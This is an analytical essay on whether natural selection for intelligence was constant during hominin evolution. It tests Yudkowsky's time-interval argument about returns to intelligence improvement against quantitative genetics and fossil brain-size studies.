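# Was Selection Pressure for Intelligence Constant During Human Evolution?

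## The argument from hominin evolution and the premise it needs

Human intelligence evolved over several million years among the hominins, the members of the human lineage after its split from the chimpanzee lineage. Over the last four million years, the hominin brain more than tripled in volume. Biologists broadly agree that natural selection played a large part in this. They disagree about what made intelligence advantageous, and therefore about whether selection for it was about equally strong throughout or much stronger at some times than at others.

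The disagreement also bears on an argument about artificial intelligence. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that minds do not become sharply harder to improve as they get better, citing the pace of hominin evolution as evidence. He compared how long successive steps took, but time is a fair measure of how much selection went into each step only if selection for intelligence stayed roughly constant.

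### Terms and dates

In biology, fitness is the number of offspring an individual can expect to have, usually relative to the population average. Natural selection happens when members of a population differ in a trait, the difference affects their fitness, and their offspring tend to inherit the trait. The fitter variants then become more common with each generation. An adaptation is a trait that spread because it increased its bearers' fitness.

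Selection pressure for intelligence is how much an individual's expected reproduction rises with a small gain in cognitive ability. It can be zero even in an intelligent species. If the most intelligent members leave no more offspring than the least intelligent, selection does not make the next generation more intelligent.

Cognition does not fossilise, so researchers use endocranial volume, the space inside the braincase, as a proxy. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) compiles the volumes in this table. For comparison, a chimpanzee averages 405 ml.

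| Species | Earliest date | Mean volume | Range | Skulls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | about 3.9 million years ago | 446 ml | 387–550 ml | 4 |
| *Homo erectus* (Java and China) | about 2 million years ago | 959 ml | 780–1,225 ml | 15 |
| *Homo sapiens*, Pleistocene | 300,000 to 400,000 years ago | 1,499 ml | 1,285–1,775 ml | 29 |
| *Homo sapiens*, living | present | 1,330 ml | 1,250–1,730 ml | over 500 |

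The genus *Australopithecus* is about 4.2 million years old, slightly older than the species in the table. The date for *Homo erectus* has recently become more certain. Ancient Herald's *Adult Homo erectus fossil from Drimolen dated to 2 million years* (2026) describes a skull fragment from Drimolen cave in South Africa that places an adult of the species there about 200,000 years before the traditional date. Sources differ on the age of *Homo sapiens*. Live Science's *Homo erectus* puts it at 300,000 years, and the Natural History Museum's *Homo erectus our ancient ancestor* puts it at perhaps 400,000.

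Several hominin species usually lived at the same time, rather than succeeding one another in a single line. *Homo erectus* survived in Indonesia until long after *Homo sapiens* had appeared in Africa. The boundaries between species are also partly conventional. The museum counts the small-brained skulls from Dmanisi in Georgia as probable early *Homo erectus*, so its brain-size range for the species starts at 550 ml, whereas Tattersall and colleagues leave them out. Any measure of progress "from *Australopithecus* to *erectus*" therefore depends on where one decides that *erectus* begins.

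### Why returns matter

I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, suggested in 1965 that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could build a cleverer successor, which could build a cleverer one still. Good called the outcome an intelligence explosion and thought it was certain to follow. Others have disputed this, and much of the disagreement is about returns, meaning how much a given amount of work improves a mind and whether the same work yields less improvement once the mind is better.

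Yudkowsky illustrates the point with a nuclear pile, whose behaviour depends on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. The reaction dies away if k is below one and grows if it is above one. The first pile, in Chicago in 1942, had a k of only 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. Similarly, if each improvement to an AI system makes possible a smaller one, the improvements dwindle, but if each makes possible a larger one, progress accelerates.

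In the pessimistic case, ability grows only with the logarithm of the work put in, as performance does on many search problems in computer science. If the logarithm is to base ten, each extra unit of ability requires ten times as much total work. Going from 10 units of work to 100 takes 90 more units, and the next equal gain in ability, from 100 to 1,000, takes 900 more. Each gain takes ten times as much additional work as the one before, which is the source of the figure of ten in the argument about hominins.

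The question is still open for AI. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argued that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculated that acceleration would sustain itself if one more point on an index of AI capabilities raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimate 9% for the period since coding agents appeared, with signs that it is rising. Such estimates rest on a few years of data about present systems. Hominin evolution is appealing as evidence because it is the only known case in which a process took brains from the level of apes to the level of people who do science.

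### The argument from time intervals

Yudkowsky's argument, with its tacit step written in, runs as follows:

1. The change from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the change from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.
2. The later change brought at least roughly as much cognitive improvement as the earlier one.
3. A million years of the later period contained about as much selection for intelligence as a million years of the earlier period.
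4. Therefore the later improvement did not cost vastly more selection than the earlier one, and the returns to cumulative selection did not fall sharply.

Cumulative selection here means the total selection pressure over all the generations in a period. The claim about intervals is the safest part of the argument. Yudkowsky uses 3.2 million years for the earlier change and 1.8 million for the later one, while the dates in the table give about 1.9 and 1.7 million. Either way, the later change took less time, and no plausible redating of fossils will make it ten times as long.

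It is much harder to say whether the two changes were of similar size. Yudkowsky himself notes that palaeontologists named these species for their bones, so the names may not mark equal amounts of cognitive progress. He answers, admitting that he is hand-waving, that the throat anatomy relevant to speech, stone tools, traces of campfires and brain size all seem to have progressed linearly or somewhat faster over time. This is an impression, and there is no unit for comparing the first handaxe with the first sentence. The indicators also did not always change together. Tattersall and colleagues point out that australopiths were making stone tools, which living apes cannot do, before about 2.8 million years ago without any matching growth in their brains. Still, the argument can tolerate a lot of error here. To defend sharply falling returns on this ground alone, someone would have to claim,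 as few people would, that the change from *erectus* to *sapiens*, which ended in language and art, was several times smaller than the change from *Australopithecus* to *erectus*.

Yudkowsky also offers evidence that does not rely on dates. If each further gain in cognition took far more selection than the last, the leading species would slow down and others would close the gap. Chimpanzees should then have reached a simple protolanguage during the long time that hominins needed to get from protolanguage to full syntax. Many species are poisonous and none is far ahead of the rest, but only one species has human intelligence. This comparison is suggestive, but it has the same weakness as the argument from intervals because it assumes that chimpanzees and hominins were under comparable pressure to become cleverer. If apes gained little from extra cleverness, they would have stayed behind however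 much selection each further gain required.

### Where constancy enters

One relation makes the tacit step visible. Let A stand for the average cognitive ability of a population, S for the selection pressure on it, and R for the return, meaning the gain in ability per unit of pressure. Then at any time

rate of cognitive gain = selection pressure × return per unit of pressure

dA/dt = S × R

Fossils and artefacts are, at best, evidence about the left-hand side of the equation, the rate of gain. That rate would be steady if pressure (S) and returns (R) both stayed constant, but also if pressure doubled while returns halved. Inferring R from the rate of gain therefore requires some knowledge of S.

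If S is constant, the cumulative selection in a period is S multiplied by the length of the period, so a period half as long contains half as much selection. A graph of ability against years then has the same shape as a graph of ability against cumulative selection. In general, time can stand in for cumulative selection only when S is constant.

Yudkowsky's own intervals show how much the conclusion depends on constant selection pressure. Suppose the two changes brought equal cognitive gains. If pressure was constant, the later change took about 0.56 times (1.8/3.2) as much selection as the earlier one, so returns rose. If pressure was on average 1.8 times as strong in the later period, both changes took the same amount of selection and returns were flat. At any higher multiple, returns fell. At about eighteen times, the later change required ten times as much selection as the earlier one,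 which is the pattern of the pessimistic case. With the table's dates, that pattern requires a multiple of about eleven instead of eighteen.

Yudkowsky also uses "returns" in a second sense, when he writes of the fitness returns on cognition. These are the reproductive benefit of being cleverer, which is S, the selection pressure itself. His remarks on brain size mostly concern this benefit. The human brain uses roughly 20% of the body's energy. When a better arrangement of neurons let a brain do the same work with less tissue, selection could have shrunk the brain to save energy. Over hominin history the brain grew instead, so additional thinking must still have increased fitness by more than the extra energy use reduced it. This is good evidence that pressure for intelligence did not vanish as hominins became cleverer, but it doesn't show how much selection each gain in ability required.

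A similar mistake is possible with "constant". Yudkowsky observes that evolution worked in essentially the same way throughout the history of mammals, by mutation, recombination and selection, with no innovation on the scale of the origin of sex. This is hardly in doubt, but the strength of selection on any particular trait could still have varied, since the same process can act on fur thickness in one period and on memory in the next.

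R matters for AI once the mind itself supplies the effort, which Yudkowsky calls folding the curve in on itself. Suppose S is proportional to A instead of being set by outside pressure, so that a cleverer mind works harder or better on its own improvement. If R is constant, the rate of gain is proportional to ability, and ability grows exponentially. If returns are logarithmic, R shrinks so fast as ability rises that growth soon becomes very slow. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) covers the general case, in which the rate of gain is proportional to some power of ability. Growth is slower than exponential when the exponent is below one. If the exponent is above one, ability in the model becomes infinite in a finite time, which Ord takes to mean that something outside the model must intervene first. Yudkowsky accepts that evolution and engineers almost certainly face different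 curves of difficulty, so even a firm value of R for hominins would be only indirect evidence about machines.

### What Yudkowsky claims about constancy

An earlier version of the argument did assume constant pressure. Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff*, a post from his late 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, opens with the words "Constant natural selection pressure" and says that such pressure produced roughly linear or accelerating improvement in hominin brains. The general overview in the 2013 report still refers to "a steady pressure from natural selection". However, a footnote to the shortest statement of the time-interval argument calls it "incredibly oversimplified" and points to a fuller discussion.

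In that discussion Yudkowsky takes the opposite view of the history. The total selection that a species can undergo has mathematical limits, but selection can shift from one trait to another, and he thinks that it "almost certainly" shifted onto brains in the hominin line. Scorpions may compete through their armour, he argues, but the more hominins did with their brains, the more their success depended on them. He also considers an extreme form of the objection, in which pressure on the brain had been a thousand times stronger since *Homo erectus*. He concedes that gains per unit of selection should then look less impressive than gains per year, but argues, chiefly from the mathematics of how mutations spread, that there is still little room for sharply diminishing returns.

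Constant pressure is therefore a premise of the simple inference from time intervals, but not of Yudkowsky's considered position. Anyone who cites the intervals without his further arguments relies on it. How far the premise is from the truth depends on why intelligence evolved, and the main hypotheses fall into five families. In social hypotheses, the pressure came from other hominins, who had to be understood, won over as allies or outwitted, and who were becoming cleverer themselves. In sexual selection hypotheses, clever individuals won more or better mates, and the preference for cleverness could grow along with the trait. In cultural hypotheses, a brain that could absorb knowledge was more useful the more useful knowledge its group held. In ecological hypotheses, the pressure came from the difficulty of getting food, and a better diet supplied the energy a large brain needed. Finally,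 some biologists suspect that the large brain was partly a by-product of selection on other traits that share genes or a path of development with it. If so, growth in skull size is a poor measure of the pressure on intelligence.

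## What it means for selection pressure to be constant

The relation between pace, pressure and returns is a loose version of an equation that breeders have long used to predict how much a herd or crop will change in one generation. The exact equation shows that "constant pressure" can mean at least five different things, and that selection can be constant in one sense while changing a great deal in another.

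### Differential, heritability and gradient

Suppose a flock of sheep averages 60 kg and a farmer breeds only from animals that average 70 kg. The difference of 10 kg is the selection differential, the mean of the parents minus the mean of the generation they came from. In nature nobody picks the parents, so biologists calculate the parents' mean by weighting each individual by the number of offspring it leaves.

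The lambs will not average 70 kg. Some of the chosen sheep were heavy because they had good pasture, and they do not pass that on. Heritability, written h², is the proportion of a trait's variance that comes from additive genetic differences, the kind that make relatives alike in proportion to how closely they are related. If h² is 0.4, the lambs will average 64 kg. This is the breeder's equation:

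change in the mean = heritability × selection differential

Δz = h² × D

Textbooks usually write the breeder's equation as R = h²S, where R is the response to selection and S is the selection differential. R and S do not stand for the returns and selection pressure in Yudkowsky's argument. Houchmandzadeh (2013) points out in *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations* that this simple proportion assumes a normal distribution of the parents' genetic values, which nobody can observe directly.

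The differential is a flawed measure of pressure because it can be positive for a trait that doesn't affect reproduction. If intelligent individuals tend to be healthier, and only health affects reproduction, parents will still be more intelligent than average. The selection gradient, β, corrects for this, but only when the correlated traits have been measured. It is the slope of relative fitness on a trait with the other measured traits held fixed. A gradient of 0.01 per standard deviation means that an individual one standard deviation above the mean in that trait, and average in the others, leaves 1% more offspring than average.

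For a single trait, the breeder's equation then becomes

Δz = V × β

where V is the additive genetic variance. (If the trait is measured in standard deviations, V is the same number as h².) This has the form of the earlier relation, with β as the selection pressure and V as the return. Diminishing returns would mean that useful genetic variation for better cognition became scarcer as hominins became cleverer.

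In 1979 the evolutionary geneticist Russell Lande extended the equation to any number of traits:

Δz = Gβ

Here Δz is a list of the changes in all the trait means and β is the list of their gradients. G is a square table with the genetic variance of each trait on its diagonal and the genetic covariance of each pair elsewhere. A covariance is positive if the genes that raise one trait tend to raise the other as well. With two traits, the equation for the first is

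Δz₁ = G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂

The first term is the change in the trait due to selection on the trait itself, and the second is the change due to selection on other traits.

### Five kinds of constancy

The weakest claim is that selection always favored more intelligence. A selection gradient of 0.0001 in one age and 0.1 in another would satisfy it, even though the pressure differed a thousandfold. Yudkowsky's point that brains grew despite the energy they use supports only this kind of constancy.

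Even the direction of selection depends on the time span averaged over. Suppose the gradient alternates between +0.2 for ten generations and almost −0.2 for the next ten, with a heritability of 0.5. The trait swings up and down by a full standard deviation while its long-run average barely moves. In *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits*, a review of the theory, Kopp and Matuszewski (2013) note that randomly fluctuating selection can be strong in every generation yet produce little net change. They also show how harsh a single episode can be, citing a drought in which the average beak size of Darwin's finches increased by 0.66 standard deviations and 85% of the birds died.

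The time-interval argument needs the stricter condition of a constant gradient, so that a given gain in ability always brings the same percentage of extra offspring. If the gradient stays at 0.001 and the heritability falls from 0.5 to 0.25, evolution slows by half, and an observer would be right to read the slowdown as a fall in returns. But whether the gradient is constant depends on the unit. The standard deviation of brain size in living people is about 10% of the mean. If the same was true in the past, one standard deviation was about 45 ml in *Australopithecus afarensis* and is about 130 ml today. A gradient that stayed the same per standard deviation would have fallen by two thirds per millilitre.

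Yudkowsky's remark that selection shifted onto brains concerns a different quantity, the share of all selection that falls on intelligence. If traits are uncorrelated, each accounts for a part of the variance in fitness equal to the square of its gradient. If the gradient is 0.1 for intelligence and 0.3 for resistance to disease, and nothing else is under selection, intelligence has a tenth of the total (0.01 out of 0.10). If the disease then becomes milder and the gradient for resistance drops to 0.1, the share of intelligence rises to a half, even though a clever individual has the same advantage as before. So the share can grow without the pressure growing, but if the total stays about the same, a growing share does mean growing pressure.

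The picture changes again if there is a best value for the trait at any given time and that value moves. Biologists call this a moving optimum. Larger brains are favoured only because the average brain is somewhat smaller than the current optimum, and the pressure depends on the gap. Near the optimum, the gradient is roughly the gap divided by a number w, which is large if fitness falls off gently on either side and small if it falls off steeply. When the optimum first begins to move, the population lags behind, the gap widens and selection strengthens. Eventually the population moves as fast as the optimum and follows it at a constant distance. If the optimum moves by k in each generation, that distance is

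gap = k × w / V

With a pace of 0.0001 standard deviations per generation, a w of 20 and a V of 0.5, the gap is only 0.004 standard deviations, which is less than half a millilitre for a brain of 1,000 ml. A constant gap gives a constant gradient only if w is also constant, because halving w doubles the pressure that the same gap produces.

The moving optimum also makes it hard to infer returns from the pace of evolution. If V is halved, each unit of pressure achieves half as much, and the population falls further behind until the gap, and with it the gradient, has doubled. It then evolves as fast as before, because the increased pressure makes up for the lower return. This compensation has a limit, since a population too far from its optimum dies out. Kopp and Matuszewski put the highest pace that populations can usually sustain at about 0.1 standard deviations per generation.

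Finally, "pressure" can mean the net effect of a trait on reproduction, after subtracting its disadvantages from its benefits. Suppose an extra standard deviation of brain size leads to 1% more offspring through better decisions, but 0.8% fewer because of the food it requires. The net advantage is 0.2%. If a richer diet reduces the loss to 0.6%, the net advantage doubles, although the benefit of thinking has not changed. The need for food is not the only disadvantage. According to *Slowly but Surely*, a 2025 study of primates, larger brains improve the survival of the young, but animals with larger brains mature more slowly and so begin to reproduce later.

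### Selection on brain size and selection on cognition

How a species becomes more intelligent determines which of these quantities is the selection pressure for intelligence. If every gain in ability requires more brain tissue, the pressure is the net push. If better wiring can also improve ability in a brain of the same size, selection on cognition is distinct from selection on brain size, and Lande's equation can treat them as two traits.

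In the following invented case, the selection gradient on cognition is constant at 0.01. The gradient on brain size is negative because, at a given level of cognition, a larger brain uses more energy without any added benefit. Each trait has a genetic variance of 0.5, and their genetic covariance is 0.2. Changes are in standard deviations per generation.

| Gradient on brain size | Change in brain size | Change in cognition |
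|---|---|---|
| −0.004 | 0 | 0.0042 |
| −0.003 | 0.0005 | 0.0044 |
| −0.002 | 0.0010 | 0.0046 |

At the highest cost, the skulls would not change for as long as these conditions lasted, but cognition would keep improving. When the cost falls from 0.003 to 0.002, brains grow twice as fast, but cognition improves less than 5% faster. Someone with only the skulls might infer a long pause and then a sharp rise in the demand for intelligence, although that demand was constant throughout.

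The opposite error is also possible, if the brain grew as a by-product. In the growth model in *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025), for example, brain size has no direct effect on fitness. *Evolving a Field* (Roseman and Auerbach, 2026), which estimates the strength of selection on hominin brains, therefore describes its figures as selection on some combination of traits connected with brain volume, which may not include volume itself.

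### How little selection the trend required

Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, merged fourteen earlier data sets into one series of 233 fossils covering 3.19 million years. The trend line through the logarithms of their volumes rises from about 375 ml to about 1,410 ml. With the standard deviation of living people, that is a rise of 13.3 standard deviations. At 25 years to a generation it took 127,600 generations, so the average change was

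13.28 / 127,600 = 0.000104 standard deviations per generation

For a brain of 1,000 ml, this is a hundredth of a millilitre per generation, or one millilitre in about 2,400 years.

The breeder's equation converts the pace into an amount of selection. Nobody can measure the heritability of brain size in an extinct species, but 0.5 is a convenient assumption. The selection differential must then have averaged 0.000104 / 0.5, or about 0.00021 standard deviations. Truncation, in which everyone below some threshold fails to reproduce and everyone above it does equally well, produces this differential while excluding the fewest individuals. Excluding the lowest one in 20,000 would be enough to match the fossil trend. In a normal distribution, these individuals are on average about 4.1 standard deviations below the mean, so the mean of the rest is higher by 4.1 / 20,000, which is 0.00021.

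In a population of 5,000, this comes to one individual every four generations. If selection worked gradually instead, a person whose brain was one standard deviation above average would have needed only 0.02% more offspring. In a population of stable size, that is one extra surviving child for every 2,400 such people.

The result does not depend much on the assumed heritability. A heritability of 0.25 raises the fraction to one in 9,500. The genetic variance that Roseman and Auerbach use corresponds to a heritability of about 0.9, which gives one in 37,000. These fractions are lower limits, because real selection is less efficient than truncation. People four standard deviations below the mean may also have small brains because of an injury or a rare mutation, in which case their failure to reproduce would shift the population less than the equation predicts.

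Lande's 1979 paper, which applied his equation to brain and body size, contains a similar calculation, called the minimum selective mortality. With several traits, the selection that causes the fewest deaths removes those who score lowest on an index of all the traits, each weighted by its gradient. This can require more selection than for one trait, because selection may have to stop a second, correlated trait from changing with the first. For hominin brains the difference is probably small. Lande suggested a correlation between brain and body size of around 0.2 in primates, at which keeping the body the same size while the brain grows requires only 2% more selection than the single-trait calculation gives. Even at a correlation of 0.8, it would require only two thirds more.

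The next table shows how soon stronger truncation would have produced the whole rise of 13.3 standard deviations, again with a heritability of 0.5.

| Lowest fraction removed | Change per generation (standard deviations) | Generations needed | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.0001 | 129,000 | 3.2 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0017 | 7,900 | 200,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.013 | 990 | 25,000 |
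| 1 in 10 | 0.098 | 140 | 3,400 |

The total would have been the same if selection had removed the lowest 1% in fewer than one generation in a hundred and had been absent in all the others. The bottom row is less realistic because it assumes that genetic variation stays plentiful through very rapid change, and because its pace is close to the limit that Kopp and Matuszewski consider sustainable.

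### What a trend can hide

Selection in the wild is usually far stronger than the average selection needed to produce the long-run growth of the hominin brain. To compare traits measured in different units, biologists often express the selection gradient as the percentage change in fitness associated with a 1% change in the trait. On this scale, fitness itself has a gradient of 1, and the median for traits studied in natural populations is about 0.28. Roseman and Auerbach give 0.01 for the long-run growth of the hominin brain, which appears to be ten times too high. The brain grew by a proportion of 0.0000104 per generation, and dividing this by their estimate of genetic variance, 0.009, gives about 0.001. Typical selection in the wild is therefore about 250 times stronger than the long-run average for the hominin brain.

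Du, Zipkin and colleagues, in *Pattern and process in hominin brain size evolution are scale-dependent*, concluded from a similar comparison that the pressure must have fluctuated. They calculated that steady selection at the median strength would enlarge a brain by a factor of 1.2 in 300,000 years. Growth within hominin lineages was slower than this in all but one of their intervals. To match the average growth, they would have had to halve the selection gradient to 0.14, a value that field studies cannot reliably distinguish from zero. They proposed instead that episodes of selection for larger brains alternated with periods of stability or random change, and that these were too short to distinguish in the fossil record. They used a genetic variance about 150 times lower than Roseman and Auerbach's. With the higher figure, steady selection at the median strength would have enlarged the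 brain to an absurd size, making the gap between predicted and observed growth much larger.

Their proposal is plausible, especially if brains were following an optimum that moved slowly. But it does not follow from the slow pace alone, because a gradient of 0.001 in every generation for three million years would fit the average just as well. Fieldwork on living animals could not settle the matter either, because selection can be real but too weak for a field study to detect. *Endocranial volume is variable and heritable, but not related to fitness*, a study of free-ranging rhesus macaques on Cayo Santiago, found no link between brain size and reproductive success. But if the standard deviation of lifetime reproductive success is about equal to its mean, a study would need something like a hundred million animals to detect an advantage of 0.02% per standard deviation of brain size.

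Extrapolating from the fossil series, Gingerich infers a typical change of 0.15 standard deviations from one generation to the next, more than a thousand times the long-run average. This is weak evidence that selection fluctuated, because the figure includes changes in either direction, and Kopp and Matuszewski warn that the method is sensitive to measurement error when the real changes are small. Some of the change could also be chance. In a small population the average drifts because some individuals happen to leave more offspring than others. Kopp and Matuszewski put the typical drift at about 0.025 standard deviations per generation in a population of 1,000 with a heritability of 0.5, which is well over a hundred times the long-run average.

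Drift rarely keeps the same direction for long, so it is a poor explanation of the whole trend. Roseman and Auerbach estimate that drift alone would have had about a one in 2,000 chance of producing so large an increase under one model, and one in 50 under another. Selection almost certainly contributed, but we cannot tell from the size of the increase when selection was strong.

An uneven trend is equally ambiguous. Gingerich finds two phases of growth in brain size, each preceded by a long phase of little change. Stronger selection for cognition could have started the growth, but so could easier access to energy or more genetic variation under the same selection. The average brain size in a set of fossils from several species also rises when a small-brained species dies out. Schluter and Smith (1986), who studied inheritance in song sparrows on a Canadian island, noted that one can infer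 past selection from an observed response only if one knows the genetic parameters. They could estimate these parameters by comparing related sparrows, but nobody has the variances and covariances in G for hominins of a million years ago, or any direct measurement of their cognition.

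## What fossil brain sizes show about the pace of change

Fossils show how fast brain size increased, but not how strong selection was. Brains could have grown at a steady pace across generations even while selection pressure changed, if the growth produced by a given amount of pressure changed in the opposite direction.

"Steady" growth in brain volume can mean adding the same number of millilitres every million years or the same percentage. Most researchers use percentages, so they plot the logarithm of volume against time. Du and colleagues do so because they consider a doubling from 400 to 800 ml more biologically meaningful than a rise from 1,000 to 1,400 ml. Using percentages also suits the breeder's equation, which predicts change in standard deviations. If the standard deviation is always about a tenth of the mean, equal percentage changes are equal numbers of standard deviations.

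Gingerich's trend line is straight on a logarithmic plot, which means that brain size in millilitres grows exponentially. The line rises by 52% per million years, adding about 190 ml in the first million years and about 480 ml in the last. Yudkowsky's impression that brain size rose linearly or somewhat faster is therefore correct in millilitres, even if the percentage rate never changed.

### Phases of growth and pause

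The percentage rate of brain growth probably did change. Gingerich pooled his 233 skulls without dividing them into species and sorted them into 100,000-year bins, roughly the error in a typical fossil's date. After smoothing the averages slightly, he found that brain size changed little from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, grew until 1.5 million years ago, changed little again until 0.7 million years ago, and then grew until about 10,000 years ago.

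To separate real trends from random wandering, he used the fact that measured evolutionary rates shrink as the interval between measurements lengthens. Suppose two skulls come from the same population, 100 generations apart. Two random members of a population differ by about 1.1 standard deviations on average, so the apparent rate is 0.011 standard deviations per generation even if the population did not change at all. The long-run trend of 0.0001 standard deviations per generation would contribute only 0.01 standard deviations in that time. If the skulls are 100,000 generations apart, the trend has moved the average by 10 standard deviations, while the chance difference is still about 1.1 and adds only 0.00001 to the rate. Real fluctuations also add less to the rate over long intervals, because rises and falls cancel out.

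How quickly the rates shrink as the interval lengthens depends on the kind of change. If a population stays the same, the rate over an interval ten times as long is a tenth as high. In a random walk, differences grow with the square root of time, so the rate over that longer interval is about a third as high. Under steady growth, the rate is the same at every interval. Gingerich applied this test to every run of five or more bins, and his four phases are the runs that differ significantly from a random walk.

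The phases depend partly on the size of the bins. The two periods of growth no longer differ from a random walk when the bins are 50,000 years wide, and the same is true of the two pauses when the bins are 200,000 years wide. The estimated change per generation varies even more with the method, from 0.15 standard deviations with the raw data to 0.009 after binning, 0.003 after binning and smoothing, and 0.0001 for a single line through all the fossils. The dates of the turning points are also uncertain. The start of the final phase is uncertain by 700,000 years, because some runs that qualify as growth begin 1.1 million years ago and some that qualify as a pause last until 0.4 million years ago.

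In *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?* (2021), DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues used a simpler method on a larger collection of 985 skulls, most from the last 10,000 years. They fitted connected straight lines to the logarithms of brain volume and estimated from the data where the slope changed. Excluding four skulls of small-brained late species, they found breaks at 2.10 and 1.49 million years ago, and a third very recent one. The table compares their rates with those in Gingerich's phases.

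| Million years ago | Gingerich | Growth per million years, DeSilva and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| before 2.1 | little change | 7% |
| 2.1 to 1.5 | growth | 124% |
| 1.5 to 0.7 | little change | 55% |
| 0.7 to 0.01 | growth | 55% |

In both analyses, brain size began to increase rapidly about two million years ago, and the increase slowed half a million years later. The rapid increase is still present after correcting for body mass. According to *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* (2026), australopiths had brains of the size expected for apes of their body size, and relative brain size began to rise steeply when *Homo* appeared, which the paper dates to about 2.5 million years ago.

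The second pause is less certain, since DeSilva and colleagues estimate that brains kept growing through it. But their figure of 55% is an average over the last 1.5 million years, and it is not very certain either. Villmoare and Grabowski (2022) refitted the same data in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction …?* Their fit moved the second break to 1.3 million years ago and lowered the growth rate after it to 38% per million years, with a standard error almost as large as the rate.

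By DeSilva and colleagues' figures, the pace rose about twelvefold at the first break and then fell by almost half. If returns were constant and nothing else affected the average, selection pressure must have changed by the same factors. It would still have been weak compared with selection in wild populations, since even the fastest phase amounts to only 0.0002 standard deviations per generation. With a heritability of 0.5, this change could have occurred if only the smallest-brained one in 10,000 individuals failed to reproduce.

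### Growth within species and replacement between them

Average brain size across a group of species can also rise because a large-brained species appears or a small-brained one dies out. The palaeontologists Stephen Jay Gould and Niles Eldredge proposed that most species change little between brief bursts of evolution. The review *Through Time and Across Traits* (2026) recounts that they saw no gradual brain growth within any hominin species and attributed the hominin trend to the greater success of species with larger brains. If they were right, we can learn little from the trend about whether cleverer individuals had more children than their neighbours.

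Du and colleagues tested this by splitting each rise in average brain size into growth within lineages, first appearances of species and last appearances. Growth within lineages accounted for 88% of the total when they divided the fossils into few species and 64% when they divided them into many. The rest was concentrated in a few periods. Around two million years ago, the appearance of *Homo* and the disappearance of the southern African australopiths both raised the average. Between 1.4 and 1.1 million years ago, much of the rise came from the extinction in eastern Africa of *Paranthropus*, a heavy-jawed relative with a brain of about 500 ml.

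That extinction helps explain why Du and colleagues found no second pause. They compared six models of brain size across the whole group between 3.2 and 0.5 million years ago, and gradual growth fitted by far the best. Gingerich had removed *Paranthropus* from his series as a separate branch, so its disappearance could not raise his average. Also, none of the six models allowed more than one change of pattern, so Du and colleagues did not test for four alternating phases.

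Tattersall and colleagues side more with Gould and Eldredge. They call the pattern "extremely episodic and irregular" and hold that most increases coincided with the arrival of new species. Their best example is eastern Africa, where brain sizes show no upward trend between about 1.6 million and 900,000 years ago. Roughly in order of age, the skulls measure 848, 804, 900, 1,067, 995 and 700–800 ml. Then, about 600,000 years ago, *Homo heidelbergensis* appears in Africa and Europe with an average brain size of 1,227 ml. In Java, by contrast, the average rises from 917 ml at Sangiran, over a million years ago, to 1,148 ml at Ngandong, about 110,000 years ago.

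Much of this disagreement is about classification. The Javanese skulls show brain growth within a species if the Ngandong people are counted as *Homo erectus*, but a step between two species if they are classed as a separate one, which Tattersall and colleagues think possible. Du and colleagues' estimate of the share of growth that occurred within lineages is 88% or 64%, depending on such decisions. Even the lower figure is most of the growth, which is hard to reconcile with a history of static species.

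### Evidence for acceleration

The most elaborate analysis also finds growth within species. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, compiled the volumes of 285 hominin skulls and 431 estimates of body mass. They used 1,000 plausible family trees instead of one. They also made 1,000 versions of the data, each time giving every skull a random date from its possible range and, if its species was disputed, randomly assigning it to one of the candidate species. Their statistical model separated differences between species from change within each species over the time it existed.

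Brains became larger over time within species, but differences in brain size between species were not significantly related to date once the model had allowed for body mass and shared ancestry. Later species did have larger brains on average, but they also had larger bodies. Brain size also increased faster within later species. It rose slowly in *Australopithecus africanus* and quickly in *Homo heidelbergensis* and *Homo sapiens*. The correlation between a species' date and its rate of increase was 0.74, or 0.9 without the Neanderthals, who had the fastest increase.

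Püschel and colleagues conclude that their results challenge the idea of a single, constant, low-level pressure throughout hominin evolution. For this idea they cite a 2003 study by Sang-Hee Lee and Milford Wolpoff, *The pattern of evolution in Pleistocene human brain size*, which argued for gradual growth. The new analysis is direct evidence only against a constant rate of growth. Püschel and colleagues take the different rates to suggest different intensities of selection, but differences in genetic variation or energy supply could also have produced them.

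The acceleration is less certain than the correlation suggests. Püschel and colleagues compared their models using the deviance information criterion, which combines a measure of fit with a penalty for complexity. Lower scores are better. A model in which each species has its own rate of growth scored −939, much better than the −888 for a model in which the rate changes only with the species' date. Rates evidently differed between species in ways that steady acceleration doesn't capture.

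The correction for body mass is also rough. Of the 285 skulls, 184 had no matching body, so the researchers drew a mass for each at random from those known for its species, taking date and region into account where the species had enough fossils. If bodies grew along with brains within a species, this procedure would hide part of the connection between them. But another way of filling the gaps gave the same results, and brain and body size correlate only weakly within living primate species.

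In *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*, Miller, Barton and Nunn (2019) had already found acceleration by a different method. They first used data from other primates to predict each hominin's brain size from its body mass. The prediction for *Homo sapiens* is 438 ml, but their fossil sample averages 1,478 ml, an excess of 238%. The excess is 121% for *Homo erectus* and 59% for *Australopithecus afarensis*. They then used AICc, another score on which lower is better, to compare four explanations of how the excess arose.

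| Model | AICc |
|---|---|
| Growth in a consistent direction, accelerating | −23.38 |
| Accelerating change in no consistent direction | −21.93 |
| Growth in a consistent direction at a steady rate | −17.56 |
| Random change at a steady rate | −14.58 |

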